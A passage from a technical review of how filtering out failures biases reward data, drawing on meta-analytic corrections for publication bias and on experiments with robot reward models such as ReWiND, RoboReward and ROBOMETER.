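However, the estimates are very sensitive. If the cut-off is 3 and the kept scores average 3.80, for example, the estimate depends on the standard deviation of the kept scores.

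| Standard deviation of kept scores | Estimated true mean | Estimated share deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 3.6 | 16% |
| 0.60 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 0.68 | 1.5 | 84% |

A slight departure from the normal shape could change the spread by this much. The analyst can partly check for this by refitting the model to only the scores above a higher cut-off, such as 3.5. If the scores are normally distributed, the estimates should differ only by sampling error.

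The check can't detect anything unusual among the deleted scores. If the robot scored 1 in a fifth of its attempts because it dropped the mug immediately, and its other scores were normally distributed around 3, the true mean would be 2.6. The kept scores would look the same without those attempts, so truncated regression would still estimate 3.0. Truncated regression also doesn't work for pass-or-fail outcomes, because the kept scores are all the same.

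## Detecting and correcting hidden failures with methods from meta-analysis

Truncated regression fails on single pass-or-fail outcomes because the kept outcomes are all passes. Grouping outcomes by task makes them more informative. For example, if a developer keeps only the problems that a language model solved at least once in four tries, the distribution of success counts among those problems gives information about the discarded ones.

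Meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, but studies with disappointing results often stay unpublished, and usually nobody has a list of them, so researchers have long had to work with truncated samples. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Sungmin Lee (2026) cites a finding that researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results from one set of US-funded experiments. In another comparison, 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers reported positive results, against 44% of 71 papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome, though the second group may also have tested less likely hypotheses. Lee argues that language models trained on this literature will overestimate how often experiments succeed, and proposes tests but has not run them.

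The parts of a meta-analysis correspond to reward data as follows.

| Meta-analysis | Reward data |
|---|---|
| A study | A task, or a batch of recordings, with several attempts |
| The estimated effect | The success rate over those attempts |
| The precision of the estimate | The number of attempts |
| An unpublished study | A task with no surviving attempts |
| The threshold for publication | The filter's threshold, such as one success |
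| A replication | A fresh set of attempts at the same task, all kept |

An analyst therefore needs several attempts at each task and a count of them. These methods do not work on a dataset with only one attempt per task or one correct solution per problem.

### The selection function

A selection function $w(x)$ gives the probability that a study with result $x$ reaches publication. If $f(x)$ is the distribution of results before selection, the published results follow

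$$g(x)=\frac{f(x)\,w(x)}{\int f(u)\,w(u)\,du}.$$

The integral is the overall chance of publication, and it depends on the true effect because $f$ does. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, call $g$ the truncated likelihood. An analyst who knows $w$ can look for the true effect that makes the published results most likely under $g$. Truncated regression is the special case in which $w$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off.

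In their main example, a journal publishes every statistically significant result and 10% of the rest. A result is significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when there is no effect. If the true effect is 1 standard error, the formula implies that the published estimates average 1.88 standard errors.

Multiplying $w$ by a constant doesn't change the distribution of published results, because the constant cancels. For example, a journal that publishes half of the significant results and 5% of the others produces the same distribution as one that publishes all of the significant results and 10% of the others. The data can therefore show at most how much more likely some results are to be published than others. To count the missing studies, an analyst has to assume that journals publish some class of results in full.

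### Tasks that vanish

In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 1,000 tasks four times each and succeeds with probability 0.3 on every attempt. The developer keeps a task only if at least one attempt succeeds.

| Successes out of 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of tasks | 240 | 412 | 265 | 76 | 8 |

The 240 tasks without a success vanish. The other 760 contain 1,200 successes in 3,040 attempts, so the apparent success rate is 39.5%.

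To correct this, let $w(0)=0$ and $w(k)=1$ for any other count. The truncated likelihood is then a zero-truncated binomial distribution:

$$P(k\mid k\ge1)=\frac{\binom4k p^k(1-p)^{4-k}}{1-(1-p)^4},\qquad \text{apparent success rate}=\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^4}.$$

A true rate of 0.2 would give an apparent rate of 33.9%, and 0.4 would give 46.0%. Only $p=0.3$ gives 39.5%. At that rate, $0.7^4$, or 24%, of the tasks are missing, and dividing 760 by 0.76 recovers the original 1,000. The calculation used only the kept tasks and the number of attempts at each.

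If we add 500 tasks that the model can never solve, the kept data do not change, as in the earlier binomial example. So the correction still gives a success rate of 30%, with 24% of the tasks missing. The true figures are now 20% and 49%.

Other differences in difficulty can be detected. Suppose the model succeeds 10% of the time on half of the tasks and 50% of the time on the other half. The average is still 30%, but 359 tasks have no successes and are missing from the file, so the apparent rate is 46.8%. The zero-truncated binomial gives 41% and estimates that only 12% of the tasks are missing. However, it fits badly. It predicts 243 tasks with one success and 256 with two, while the file has 271 and 212, a larger difference than chance would normally produce. An analyst who checked the fit would know that the tasks were not equally hard.

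The counts also give a lower bound that holds however difficulty varies. If $f_k$ is the expected number of tasks with $k$ successes out of four, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies

$$f_0\ge\frac{3f_1^2}{8f_2}.$$

In the first example, the lower bound is 240, which equals the true value because all the tasks were equally hard. Adding the impossible tasks raises the true value to 740 but leaves the bound at 240. With the two difficulty levels, the bound is 130 and the true value is 359. There is no upper bound, because any number of impossible tasks could be missing.

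All these calculations assume that attempts at the same task succeed or fail independently. If a badly mounted camera spoils every attempt on some mornings, whole tasks will be missing from the dataset more often than the binomial formula predicts.

They also assume that the developer deleted failed tasks rather than retrying them. In *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking*, Moss and De Bin (2019) model a similar difference between an editor who rejects weak studies and a researcher who reworks each study until it is significant. In the earlier mug example, deleting failures raised the share of upright mugs in the file from 50% to 75%, because the robot succeeds more often with upright mugs. If the operator instead retries each mug until the robot succeeds, the share stays at 50%. A correction designed for deletion would then add hard cases even though none are missing.

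### Funnel plots and the regressions based on them

The effect of the filter shrinks as the number of attempts grows. In the table, the true success rate is always 30%.

| Attempts per task | Tasks that vanish | Success rate in the kept tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 24% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 6% | 31.8% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 30.1% |

A funnel plot is a way to look for this pattern. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 5* describes it as a plot of the estimated effect (horizontal axis) against the standard error (vertical axis), with the most precise studies at the top. Without selection, the precise studies cluster near the true effect and the others spread out below them on both sides. If studies with small effects are missing, one lower corner is empty.

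Egger's test turns the plot into a regression. The analyst divides each estimate by its standard error and regresses the result on one over the standard error. Andrews and Kasy prove that the intercept is zero if there is no selection and true effects are independent of precision. Assuming that independence, an intercept clearly different from zero is evidence of selection. They add that the test has no power against some forms of selection.

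Independence is a strong assumption. *Quantitative phenotype analysis to identify, validate and compare rat disease models*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments, warns that real differences between studies, or chance, can also make a funnel plot asymmetric. A developer collecting reward data may sample more solutions to harder problems, which makes the success rate fall as the number of attempts rises even if nobody deleted any failures. Randomly choosing the number of attempts for each task would prevent this.

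Trim and fill uses the funnel plot to estimate which results are missing. Hong and Reed (2020), in *Using Monte Carlo Experiments to Select Meta-Analytic Estimators*, explain that the method removes the studies responsible for the asymmetry, one by one, until the plot is symmetric. It then puts them back along with an invented mirror image of each. The method assumes that selection caused all of the asymmetry and that the full set of results would be symmetric, but success rates often are not. For example, if a task had four successes out of four, its mirror image around a true rate of 30% would have an impossible success rate of −40%.

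PET-PEESE extrapolates to a study with no sampling error. Its first regression (PET) is

$$\text{estimate}_i=\mu+\rho\,\text{SE}_i+\text{error}_i,$$

with more weight on precise studies. If $\mu$ does not differ significantly from zero, the analyst reports it as the corrected effect. Otherwise, the analyst runs a second regression (PEESE) with $\text{SE}_i^2$ in place of $\text{SE}_i$ and reports its $\mu$. Hong and Reed give the reason for the square: when there is a real effect, very precise studies are nearly all significant, so selection hardly touches them, and the bias grows faster than a straight line as precision falls.

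The correction does not work well on vanished tasks. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tasks at each of the four numbers of attempts in the table. Pooling all the kept attempts gives a success rate of 32.7%, which is close to the true 30% because most kept attempts come from tasks with 16 attempts. With standard errors based on the number of attempts, the first regression gives 17% and the second gives 26%, so even the better estimate is further from the truth than the uncorrected one. Both are too low because the success rate among kept attempts levels off at 30% as the number of attempts grows, but the fitted lines keep falling.

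Andrews and Kasy make the same objection more generally. The average published result is not a linear function of the standard error, so the intercept is usually a biased estimate of the mean effect, even when the regression is a valid test for selection.

### P-curves and weight functions

Other methods model the filter's threshold directly. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect, and studies count as significant when it is below 0.05. The p-curve is the distribution of the significant p-values. If no study has a real effect, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so half of them are below 0.025. If every study has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, about 78% of them are below 0.025. The p-curve method estimates the effect as the value whose predicted curve is closest to the observed one.

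The p-curve uses only statistically significant studies, so missing insignificant ones do not affect it. Hong and Reed point out that it does assume all significant results are equally likely to be published. The zero-truncated binomial similarly assumes that a task with one success is as likely to be kept in the dataset as a task with four. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) notes that the p-curve provides neither a confidence interval nor a test for publication bias.

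Weight-function models estimate $w$ and the effects together. Moss and De Bin trace them to work by Hedges in 1984, which assumed a single p-value cut-off at 0.05. His 1992 model divides p-values at 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05, gives each range its own relative chance of publication, and allows true effects to differ between studies. In 1995, Vevea and Hedges let the average effect also depend on recorded features of a study, which for reward data could be the type of object or the length of the instruction.

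The three-parameter version estimates the mean effect, how much true effects vary, and the chance of publishing an insignificant result relative to a significant one. A fourth parameter gives negative results their own chance of publication. A similar model could estimate how much less likely a curator was to keep tasks with few successes.

It is hard to tell whether low success counts are rare because the tasks are easy or because the curator removed many of the low counts. Moss and De Bin report that in a common version of the model, very different combinations of mean and variation can fit almost equally well. No method can guarantee a confidence region of finite size for these two parameters at any confidence level. They recommend Bayesian methods with prior distributions that rule out implausible values.

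Estimating $w$ also requires some results from below the threshold. In *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2025), a newer selection method called p-uniform* behaved erratically on some simulated datasets, apparently because those datasets had few or no nonsignificant results. A strict success filter always removes the results below the threshold, so the analyst has to know the selection rule instead of estimating it.

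### Learning the filter from replications or precision

Andrews and Kasy prove that two kinds of data can reveal the relative values of $w$ without assuming its shape. The first is a set of replications in which researchers repeat each published study and report every new result. Before selection, it is equally common for the original to give result $a$ and the replication $b$ as the other way round. If selection depends only on the original result, any imbalance among the published pairs comes from $w$:

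$$\frac{\text{frequency of original }b\text{, replication }a}{\text{frequency of original }a\text{, replication }b}=\frac{w(b)}{w(a)}.$$

Suppose 100 pairs of experiments have a significant original and an insignificant replication, and 100 have the reverse. If journals publish every significant original but only 10% of insignificant ones, 100 pairs of the first kind and 10 of the second will be published. We can infer from this ratio that significant results were ten times as likely to be published.

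Andrews and Kasy applied this method to replication projects in experimental economics and psychology and estimated that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

A developer could replicate the kept tasks by running each one again and keeping every new attempt. In the example with 760 kept tasks, the success rate in the new attempts would be 30%, which would show that the original 39.5% was inflated. About 182 tasks would fail all four new attempts. By symmetry, about 182 of the deleted tasks would have succeeded at least once if the model had tried them again. This estimate requires the two batches of attempts to be independent of each other, but not the four attempts within a batch. It misses the 58 deleted tasks that would have failed all four attempts again, and it would miss all impossible tasks, however many there were.

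The second kind of data is an ordinary meta-analysis in which studies differ in precision. If true effects are independent of precision, the imprecise studies should show the same effects as the precise ones, but with more noise. Any other difference is evidence about $w$. Andrews and Kasy prove that this comparison determines both the relative values of $w$ and the whole distribution of true effects if estimates are normally distributed and selection depends only on the estimate divided by its standard error.

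In economics and psychology, this approach used only the original studies and led to conclusions similar to those from the replications. That agreement supports the independence assumption in those two cases. In a set of studies on the minimum wage, significant negative effects on employment were about three times as likely to appear as insignificant ones. In studies of mass deworming, insignificant results seemed more likely to appear than significant ones, but the estimate was imprecise and also consistent with no selection.

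The proof does not solve the problem of impossible tasks because it assumes normally distributed errors. Under that assumption, every study has some chance of a large estimate, whatever its true effect, so studies of every kind occasionally reach publication. But a task with a success probability of zero never passes a success filter. The assumption is more reasonable for noisy graded scores, as long as every task has some chance of scoring above the threshold.

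### Selection that leaves no trace

Some filters are undetectable even though they let every kind of case through. Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, imagines an editor who calculates from each result the probability that the true effect is positive, and publishes the study with that probability. The published results then have exactly the same distribution as a complete literature in which every true effect is positive. But if the true effects across all studies follow a standard normal distribution, a third of the published studies have negative true effects.

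Faridani proves that a similar rule stays hidden when the standard errors are recorded and independent of the true effects. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because the editor considers the standard error itself, not only the ratio. A curator could do something similar unintentionally. Suppose a well-calibrated model estimates the chance that a robot can really do a task, and the curator keeps each task with that probability. The scores of the kept tasks could then look like a complete record of tasks the robot can do.

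Keeping only the best of several attempts can be hidden too. If researchers report the largest of $k$ estimates of the same effect, whose errors have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, no test on the reported results can detect it when the true effects include an independent normal component with variance of at least

$$(1-\rho)\Big(1-\frac1k\Big).$$

For the best of eight independent attempts, this is 0.875. A developer who samples eight answers per prompt and stores only the highest score would raise the scores by an average of 1.42 standard deviations of the noise. If the prompts vary enough in difficulty, and in the way the formula requires, the file looks like a complete record of easier prompts.

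Selection that is detectable in principle may also be too slight to find in practice. Faridani shows that when true effects vary continuously, no valid test has useful power if the share of affected results is around $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of results. For 10,000 results, that is about 1%.

Faridani also proposes a test that measures how far the distribution of published results is from the nearest distribution that honest reporting could produce. Given enough data, the test detects every form of selection that leaves a trace in the distribution of test statistics. It found distortions in 19,155 test statistics from leading economics journals, but none in 17,680 from large medical trials. For the reasons above, the medical result is only weak evidence that reporting was honest.

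### How accurate the corrections are

Hong and Reed compared 11 estimators in 1,620 simulated experiments, reusing the designs of four earlier studies. They found that estimators with small errors could have poor confidence intervals, and that the relative performance of the estimators depended on the number of studies and how much true effects varied.

Bartoš and colleagues rebuilt this comparison as a public benchmark that other researchers can extend. Its results page, *Complete Results*, covers 19 methods and 1,665 conditions. The table shows a selection, and its first column of numbers gives each method's average rank for overall error (root mean squared error), where lower is better. Intervals should contain the true effect 95% of the time, and when there is no effect, tests should give false positives 5% of the time.

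| Method | Rank for error | Interval coverage | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random effects (no correction) | 10.4 | 45.7% | 62.2% |
| Trim and fill | 8.5 | 54.4% | 58.6% |
| p-curve | 11.7 | None | None |
| PET-PEESE | 9.6 | 62.9% | 27.0% |
| Weight function, three parameters | 8.9 | 73.3% | 27.7% |
| Weight function, four parameters | 11.5 | 76.5% | 24.5% |
| Andrews–Kasy, ignoring sign | 6.3 | 60.9% | 58.1% |
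| Andrews–Kasy, using sign | 11.3 | 79.5% | 12.5% |
| RoBMA | 7.0 | 80.0% | 10.2% |

RoBMA (robust Bayesian meta-analysis) averages weight-function models and regressions like PET-PEESE, giving more weight to those that fit better. It had the best coverage and the fewest false positives, but one in five of its intervals still missed the true effect. It was also more conservative, detecting real effects 70% of the time, compared with 97% for the uncorrected method. Bartoš helped develop RoBMA, although other researchers designed the simulations.

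The Andrews–Kasy model that ignores sign assumes that journals treat significant positive and negative results alike. It had the smallest errors, but its false-positive rate was above 50%. The version that uses sign had a false-positive rate of 12.5% in the cases where it converged. The rate rose to 23.7% when the researchers substituted a simpler method in the other cases.

Bartoš and colleagues conclude that, for almost every method except RoBMA, a significant corrected effect is weak evidence of a real effect. Nonsignificant results were more informative.

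These simulations imitate research in medicine, psychology and economics, where a meta-analysis may have only a few dozen studies. One of the four designs used between 5 and 80 studies. A reward dataset can have thousands of tasks. That many tasks would reduce random error but would not help if the model of the filter was wrong.

### Correcting published machine-learning results

None of these studies tested the methods on reward models or preference data. The closest application is in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024), which studied the published accuracy of machine-learning models that diagnose brain disorders from scans or speech. Models usually become more accurate with more data, but in this literature the reported accuracy falls as sample size grows, much as the apparent success rate falls with more attempts per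 task.

They attribute the pattern to publication bias and overfitting, and model the accuracy that a team obtains from $n$ patients as

$$y_n=A+\alpha n^{\beta}+\zeta n^{-1/2}+\text{noise}.$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy with unlimited data, and $\alpha n^\beta$ is the shortfall from limited data, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are negative. The term $\zeta n^{-1/2}$ is the inflation from repeatedly tuning a model on the same test data. The noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. A team publishes only if its accuracy exceeds a threshold that depends on $n$.

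Saidi and colleagues fit a truncated regression with an unknown cut-off. They estimate the cut-off from the lowest published accuracy at neighbouring sample sizes, then choose the other parameters so that the predicted mean and variance of the published accuracies match the observed ones.

The method closely recovered the true curves in two kinds of simulation. In the first, the data came from the model itself. In the second, which was more demanding, twenty simulated teams trained real classifiers, overfitted them by including the test data when they chose features, and reported only accuracies above a threshold that was not given to the method.

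For real studies, nobody knows the true curve, so Saidi and colleagues compared their estimates of $A$ with later, larger studies.

| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Later study | Its sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.88 (0.84 to 0.96) | 0.91 | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.73 (0.70 to 0.81) | 0.80 | 1,100 |
| Autism | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.93) | 0.75 | 1,026 |

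Two of the three later results fall inside the intervals, which are fairly wide. The autism result is well below its interval. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the larger study's model could be improved, but the correction may also have removed too little of the bias. Three comparisons are too few to choose between these explanations, especially as a later study may have its own flaws.

Researchers can also select which datasets to report. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) considers a researcher who tests a new algorithm on many datasets and publishes only the favourable results. If the algorithm is no better than the old one, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 datasets shows a significant improvement. Requiring more datasets does not solve the problem, because a researcher with enough datasets available can report nearly half of them and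 still show a significant improvement that does not exist.

Komiyama and Maehara propose that an inspector test the algorithm on fresh datasets, chosen without regard to the results, and compare the average improvement with the published one. On 66 real datasets, gradient boosting usually beat logistic regression, a simpler method. They could make logistic regression look better by selecting datasets, but the inspector's comparison detected the selection. The inspector can make this comparison without modeling how the researcher chose the datasets, just as one can use an audit sample without modeling the filter.

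## Evidence from reward models for robots and software agents

Robotics researchers have also tested learned scores on new attempts, without modelling the filter. Tian and colleagues used attempts from RoboArena, a programme in which evaluators at several sites test robot policies on real robots. An evaluator writes an instruction, such as to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate, and several policies attempt it on the same robot from similar starting positions. The evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 100 without knowing which policy produced it.

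The researchers compared these scores with those of three reward models. Two of them use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input.

| Reward model | How it scores | What it could have learned about failure |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | A network trained on demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment | Artificial failures, made by altering the demonstrations |
| GVL | A prompt asks GPT-5, a vision-language model from 2025, to analyse the frames and score them | Whatever was in GPT-5's general training data |
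| Dopamine | A vision-language model fine-tuned on progress labels | Mainly what was in its general training data |

Many earlier studies judged such models by value-order correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow the order of the frames in an expert's video. A model that gave frame $t$ of every video the score $t/T$ would get a perfect correlation, even on a video of an empty table. Tian and colleagues instead added up each model's scores over an attempt and measured ordering accuracy, the share of pairs of attempts that these totals put in the same order as the evaluator did. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

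The three models' accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.77 for picking up and placing objects. It fell to the low or middle 0.60s for turning objects to a new position and for pouring, and was between 0.52 and 0.62 for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard.

In some videos, the rewards kept rising while the robot visibly failed. Tian and colleagues told their own robot to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. When another robot spilled nuts outside the plate, GVL and ReWiND kept raising their scores frame by frame.

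These videos are the main evidence that the models reward failures too highly, because ordering accuracy cannot show it. Adding 0.3 to every attempt's total would leave the order unchanged, and an accuracy near 0.5 could come from random errors in both directions. Summing the scores also favours long attempts, unless the videos have the same number of frames. An attempt that stalls halfway for 300 frames at a score of 0.5 totals 150, while one that finishes in 100 frames with steadily rising scores totals about 50.

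### Other explanations for the errors

Tian and colleagues attribute the errors to a shortage of failures in the training data. Their comparison of the three models can't establish this, because the models also differ in size, architecture and training labels, and none was compared with an otherwise identical model trained with real failures. They also didn't vary the share of failures between easy and hard tasks. Tool use involves small movements and contacts that are hard to see, so accuracy might fall even for a model trained on many failures.

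One of several rival explanations the researchers discuss is that the models receive no data on touch, force or sound. They reply that people can judge these behaviours accurately without such signals. This is a good reply if the evaluators had only the video, but an evaluator standing next to the robot may have noticed things its cameras missed.

Tian and colleagues also address the objection that vision-language models have already seen accidents and failures on the internet. They answer that such material rarely pairs a robot's mistakes with a human judgement of how bad they are. They consider measuring a model's uncertainty instead of collecting failures, but argue that developers who have only examples of success can hardly calibrate the rate at which a model accepts failures.

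Finally, developers could write formal rules for success instead of using learned rewards. The researchers accept that this would reduce the need for data, but say such rules have been hard to scale to the variety of the real world.

### Showing a model examples of failure

A second experiment tests their explanation more directly. Tian and colleagues kept GVL's underlying model fixed and added information about failures to its prompt, in three forms:

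- **Text:** a language model summarised the evaluators' written comments on common failures at each task.
- **Text and video:** the prompt also contained frames from real failed attempts.
- **Text, video and scores:** the prompt also gave a score for each time step of a failed attempt.

RoboArena has no scores for individual time steps, so the researchers used GVL to generate them. They ran it ten times on two attempts that an evaluator had compared, then kept a set of scores that agreed with the evaluator's choice. They put the worse attempt's scores in the prompt.

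Text alone made little or no difference. Adding video improved ordering accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing, where failures are easy to see, but did not help with tool use. Adding the scores improved accuracy by about 10% even on tool use and pouring. In one example, a robot dropped a wiper mid-task, and GVL lowered the score at that moment only when the prompt included a scored failure.

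Only the prompt changed in this experiment, so differences between models cannot explain the gains. But no prompt added successful videos in place of failures, so part of the benefit may come from seeing any example of the task from that camera. The scored examples also contain a human preference that the other prompts lack. The experiment therefore supports giving a reward model failures that people have judged, but it does not measure how the share of failures in training data affects accuracy.

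### Making failures out of successes

Since real failures are hard to collect, several groups make artificial ones. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this by playing part of a successful video backwards. It plays a demonstration of $T$ frames forward to a random frame $i$, then backwards for $k$ frames. The target score rises to $i/T$ and then falls to $(i-k)/T$. If a robot grasps a cup at frame 60 of 100 and the video then runs backwards for 20 frames, the robot seems to let go of the cup, and the target falls from 0.6 to 0.4. *ReWiND* also pairs videos with the wrong instructions and sets those targets to zero.

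For its simulated tests, ReWiND trained a reward model on five demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, along with about 356,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment. On tests that included 17 new tasks, the model's rewards scored 23% to 74% better than those of earlier reward models. Policies trained with ReWiND did about twice as well as the alternatives in simulation. ReWiND also improved the pretrained policies of a real two-armed robot fivefold.

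These comparisons don't isolate the effect of rewinding, because the competing models also differed in architecture and training method. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that a human supervisor would mark each success during reinforcement learning, and the policy received a bonus for each one. A policy could therefore learn which attempts had succeeded even when the learned reward was wrong.

Some rewound videos are physically impossible, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this does no harm because a robot will never produce them. Many real failures look nothing like a rewound success, which is a greater problem. In a rewound video of pouring, the nuts fly up into the cup and never land beside the plate. A mug in a rewound lifting video descends as slowly as the arm raised it, whereas a dropped mug falls. Tian and colleagues add that altered successes cannot faithfully represent the mistakes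 a policy makes while reacting to the results of its own actions.

Lee and colleagues create examples of failure and partial progress by pairing videos of successful robots with new instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows success if that was the instruction, partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and no progress if it was to clean the pot. Language models generate the new instructions and scores, and a vision-language model filters out doubtful ones. The researchers also cut successful videos short, keeping the original instruction but lowering the score. They compare their method to hindsight experience replay in reverse, because it relabels successes as failures.

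To test what these artificial failures add, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on different data mixtures, all of which included real successes and failures from RoboArena. The table gives the average error on the 1-to-5 scale for each mixture and for the original vision-language model before fine-tuning.

| Training data | Error over all sources | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |
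| RoboArena and successes from Open X-Embodiment | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training on Open X-Embodiment's successes without artificial failures made the overall error higher than it was with no training, as one would expect when all those videos have the top score. Adding artificial failures made the error lower than it was with no training.

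However, most of the test sources contain failures made in the same way as the training ones. On RoboArena's real failures, the artificial ones brought no improvement. The problem is whether the artificial failures resemble those of a working robot, rather than wrong labels, since people had checked every test label. Every mixture also contained RoboArena's real failures, so the experiment did not test how well artificial failures work without real ones. The mixtures also differ in size.

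A larger version of the model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest overall error of the 22 models Lee and colleagues tested. They used it to train a robot arm on two new tasks and measured success over 20 attempts.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

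RoboReward's scores were therefore accurate enough to be useful. The experiment didn't test a version of the reward model trained without artificial failures, so it doesn't show how much those failures contributed.

### Why artificial failures do not restore the missing ones

Let $p_1(x)$ be the distribution of successful episodes and $q(x)$ the distribution of artificial failures, with $m$ artificial failures for each success. A classifier trained on this mixture learns

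$$\hat P(\text{success}\mid x)=\frac{p_1(x)}{p_1(x)+m\,q(x)},\qquad\text{but the true value is}\qquad \frac{p_1(x)}{p_1(x)+m_0\,p_0(x)},$$

where $p_0(x)$ is the distribution of real failures and $m_0$ is the real number of failures per success. The developer chooses $m$ and $q$. Nothing in a file of successes reveals $m_0$ or $p_0$, so the developer cannot know whether the choice was right.

The robot that tried two routes 1,000 times each succeeded 300 times on the fast route and 900 times on the safe one. Rewinding each successful video once adds one artificial failure per success, so a classifier that sees which route the robot has taken gives both routes a 50% chance of success. Rewinding each video twice lowers both estimates to 33%. The robot really failed 700 times on the fast route and 100 times on the safe one, but the artificial failures don't show which route is safer because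 they have the same mix of routes as the successes.

The true failure rate matters less when a video already shows the outcome. A dropped mug should get a low score however often robots drop mugs. A classifier for finished attempts mainly needs examples that sufficiently resemble the failures it will have to score, and artificial failures can help provide them. A value function must predict outcomes that have not happened yet, so it needs the true failure rate. A small set of new attempts, with every success and failure kept, would help with both kinds of model.

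### Comparing successes with real failures

Real failures are hard to label. A progress score can rise steadily through a successful demonstration, but it is unclear what score each frame should have when a robot grasps a mug, drops it and tries again. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ROBOMETER* by training their model partly on comparisons between videos. If two videos have the same instruction and only one succeeded, the model learns to prefer the successful one, so nobody has to score the frames of the failure, although someone still has to know that the attempt failed.

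The dataset has more than a million episodes from 21 kinds of robot and includes many failures. The model compares successes with failures, videos of one task with videos of another, and normal videos with rewound ones. It also learns progress scores from successful demonstrations. Every video in a comparison has eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a clue to quality.

Liang and colleagues trained three versions of the model to find out what the failures contribute. The first learned only progress scores and the second added comparisons, but neither was trained on failed attempts. The third had the same training objective as the second but also used failures. They did this once with a small simulated dataset and once with the full dataset, and tested the models from the full dataset on robots and scenes outside it. The table gives Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right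 order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Version | Simulated tasks | New robots and scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress scores only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Progress, comparisons and real failures | 0.92 | 0.64 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.54 means 77% of the pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The average gap between the final rewards of successes and failures also grew when the researchers added failures, from 0.22 to 0.46 on the simulated tasks and from 0.24 to 0.32 on the new robots and scenes.

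Of all these experiments, the step from the second row to the third comes closest to changing only the share of failures, but it also changes the amount of data. In simulation, the researchers added 1,929 failures to 1,709 successes, which more than doubled the dataset. A stricter test would hold the total fixed, or add the same number of successes to a control version. On the new robots and scenes, adding comparisons without failures improved tau by 0.23, more than twice the 0.10 gained from adding failures.

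The progress-only model had a value-order correlation of 0.93 on successful videos from the new robots, but its tau was only 0.31. So a model can track progress closely in successful videos and still be poor at distinguishing success from failure.

Adding failures does not help every architecture. Liang and colleagues trained a 500-million-parameter version of ReWiND's network on the simulated data, including the failures and comparisons. Its tau was −0.14, slightly worse than guessing. They conclude that scoring unfamiliar tasks requires a large pretrained vision-language model.

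Liang and colleagues also trained policies on two simulated tasks with each version of the reward model. The policies learned fastest with the version whose training data included failures, which suggests that its better ordering matters in practice. On a real robot, the full model raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, while RoboReward raised it to 55%. They report that RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, even though its training data included deliberately mismatched instructions. The two models differ in both training data and training method, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of each. When Liang and colleagues trained their own model on RoboReward's data, its tau was 0.55, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for the two RoboReward models.

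Adding more failures to the training data will not cover every case. Liang and colleagues warn that real failures are diverse and often rare, and that their model may miss those unlike its training examples. The model also receives no touch data, so it may not detect a weak grip until the object slips.

Another way to use failed episodes is to weight states by when they occurred. *Learning Better Rewards by Understanding Failure Over Time* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to later states, which are more likely to have decided the outcome. The learned reward approximates the probability of success minus the probability of failure. It is meant to identify trap states, which never appear in success-only data because success is no longer possible from them.

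### Attempts that run out of time

Many robot attempts recorded as failures ran out of time. A robot that drops a bowl and is picking it up again when the time limit expires might have succeeded a few seconds later. Labelling the attempt a failure makes the policy look worse than it is, which is the opposite of the error caused by keeping only successful attempts. Deleting the attempt creates a different bias by leaving too few slow recoveries in the data.

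*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* proposes a correction. Its values run from −1, when the robot reaches its goal, to 1, when it never will, so lower is better. The basic update is

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)+\gamma\min\{\ell(s),\,V(s')\},$$

where $\ell(s)$ is −1 in a goal state and 1 everywhere else. A state $k$ steps before success then has the value $1-2\gamma^k$.

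The method first fits this function to the successful episodes. It then replaces $\ell(s)$ with the fitted values and applies the update to all the episodes, including those that ran out of time. Suppose that robots holding the bowl usually finish 50 steps later and $\gamma=0.99$. If another attempt runs out of time just after the robot picks up the bowl, that state gets a value of about −0.2 instead of 1. The values of earlier states in the attempt improve too, because the update passes the value backwards.

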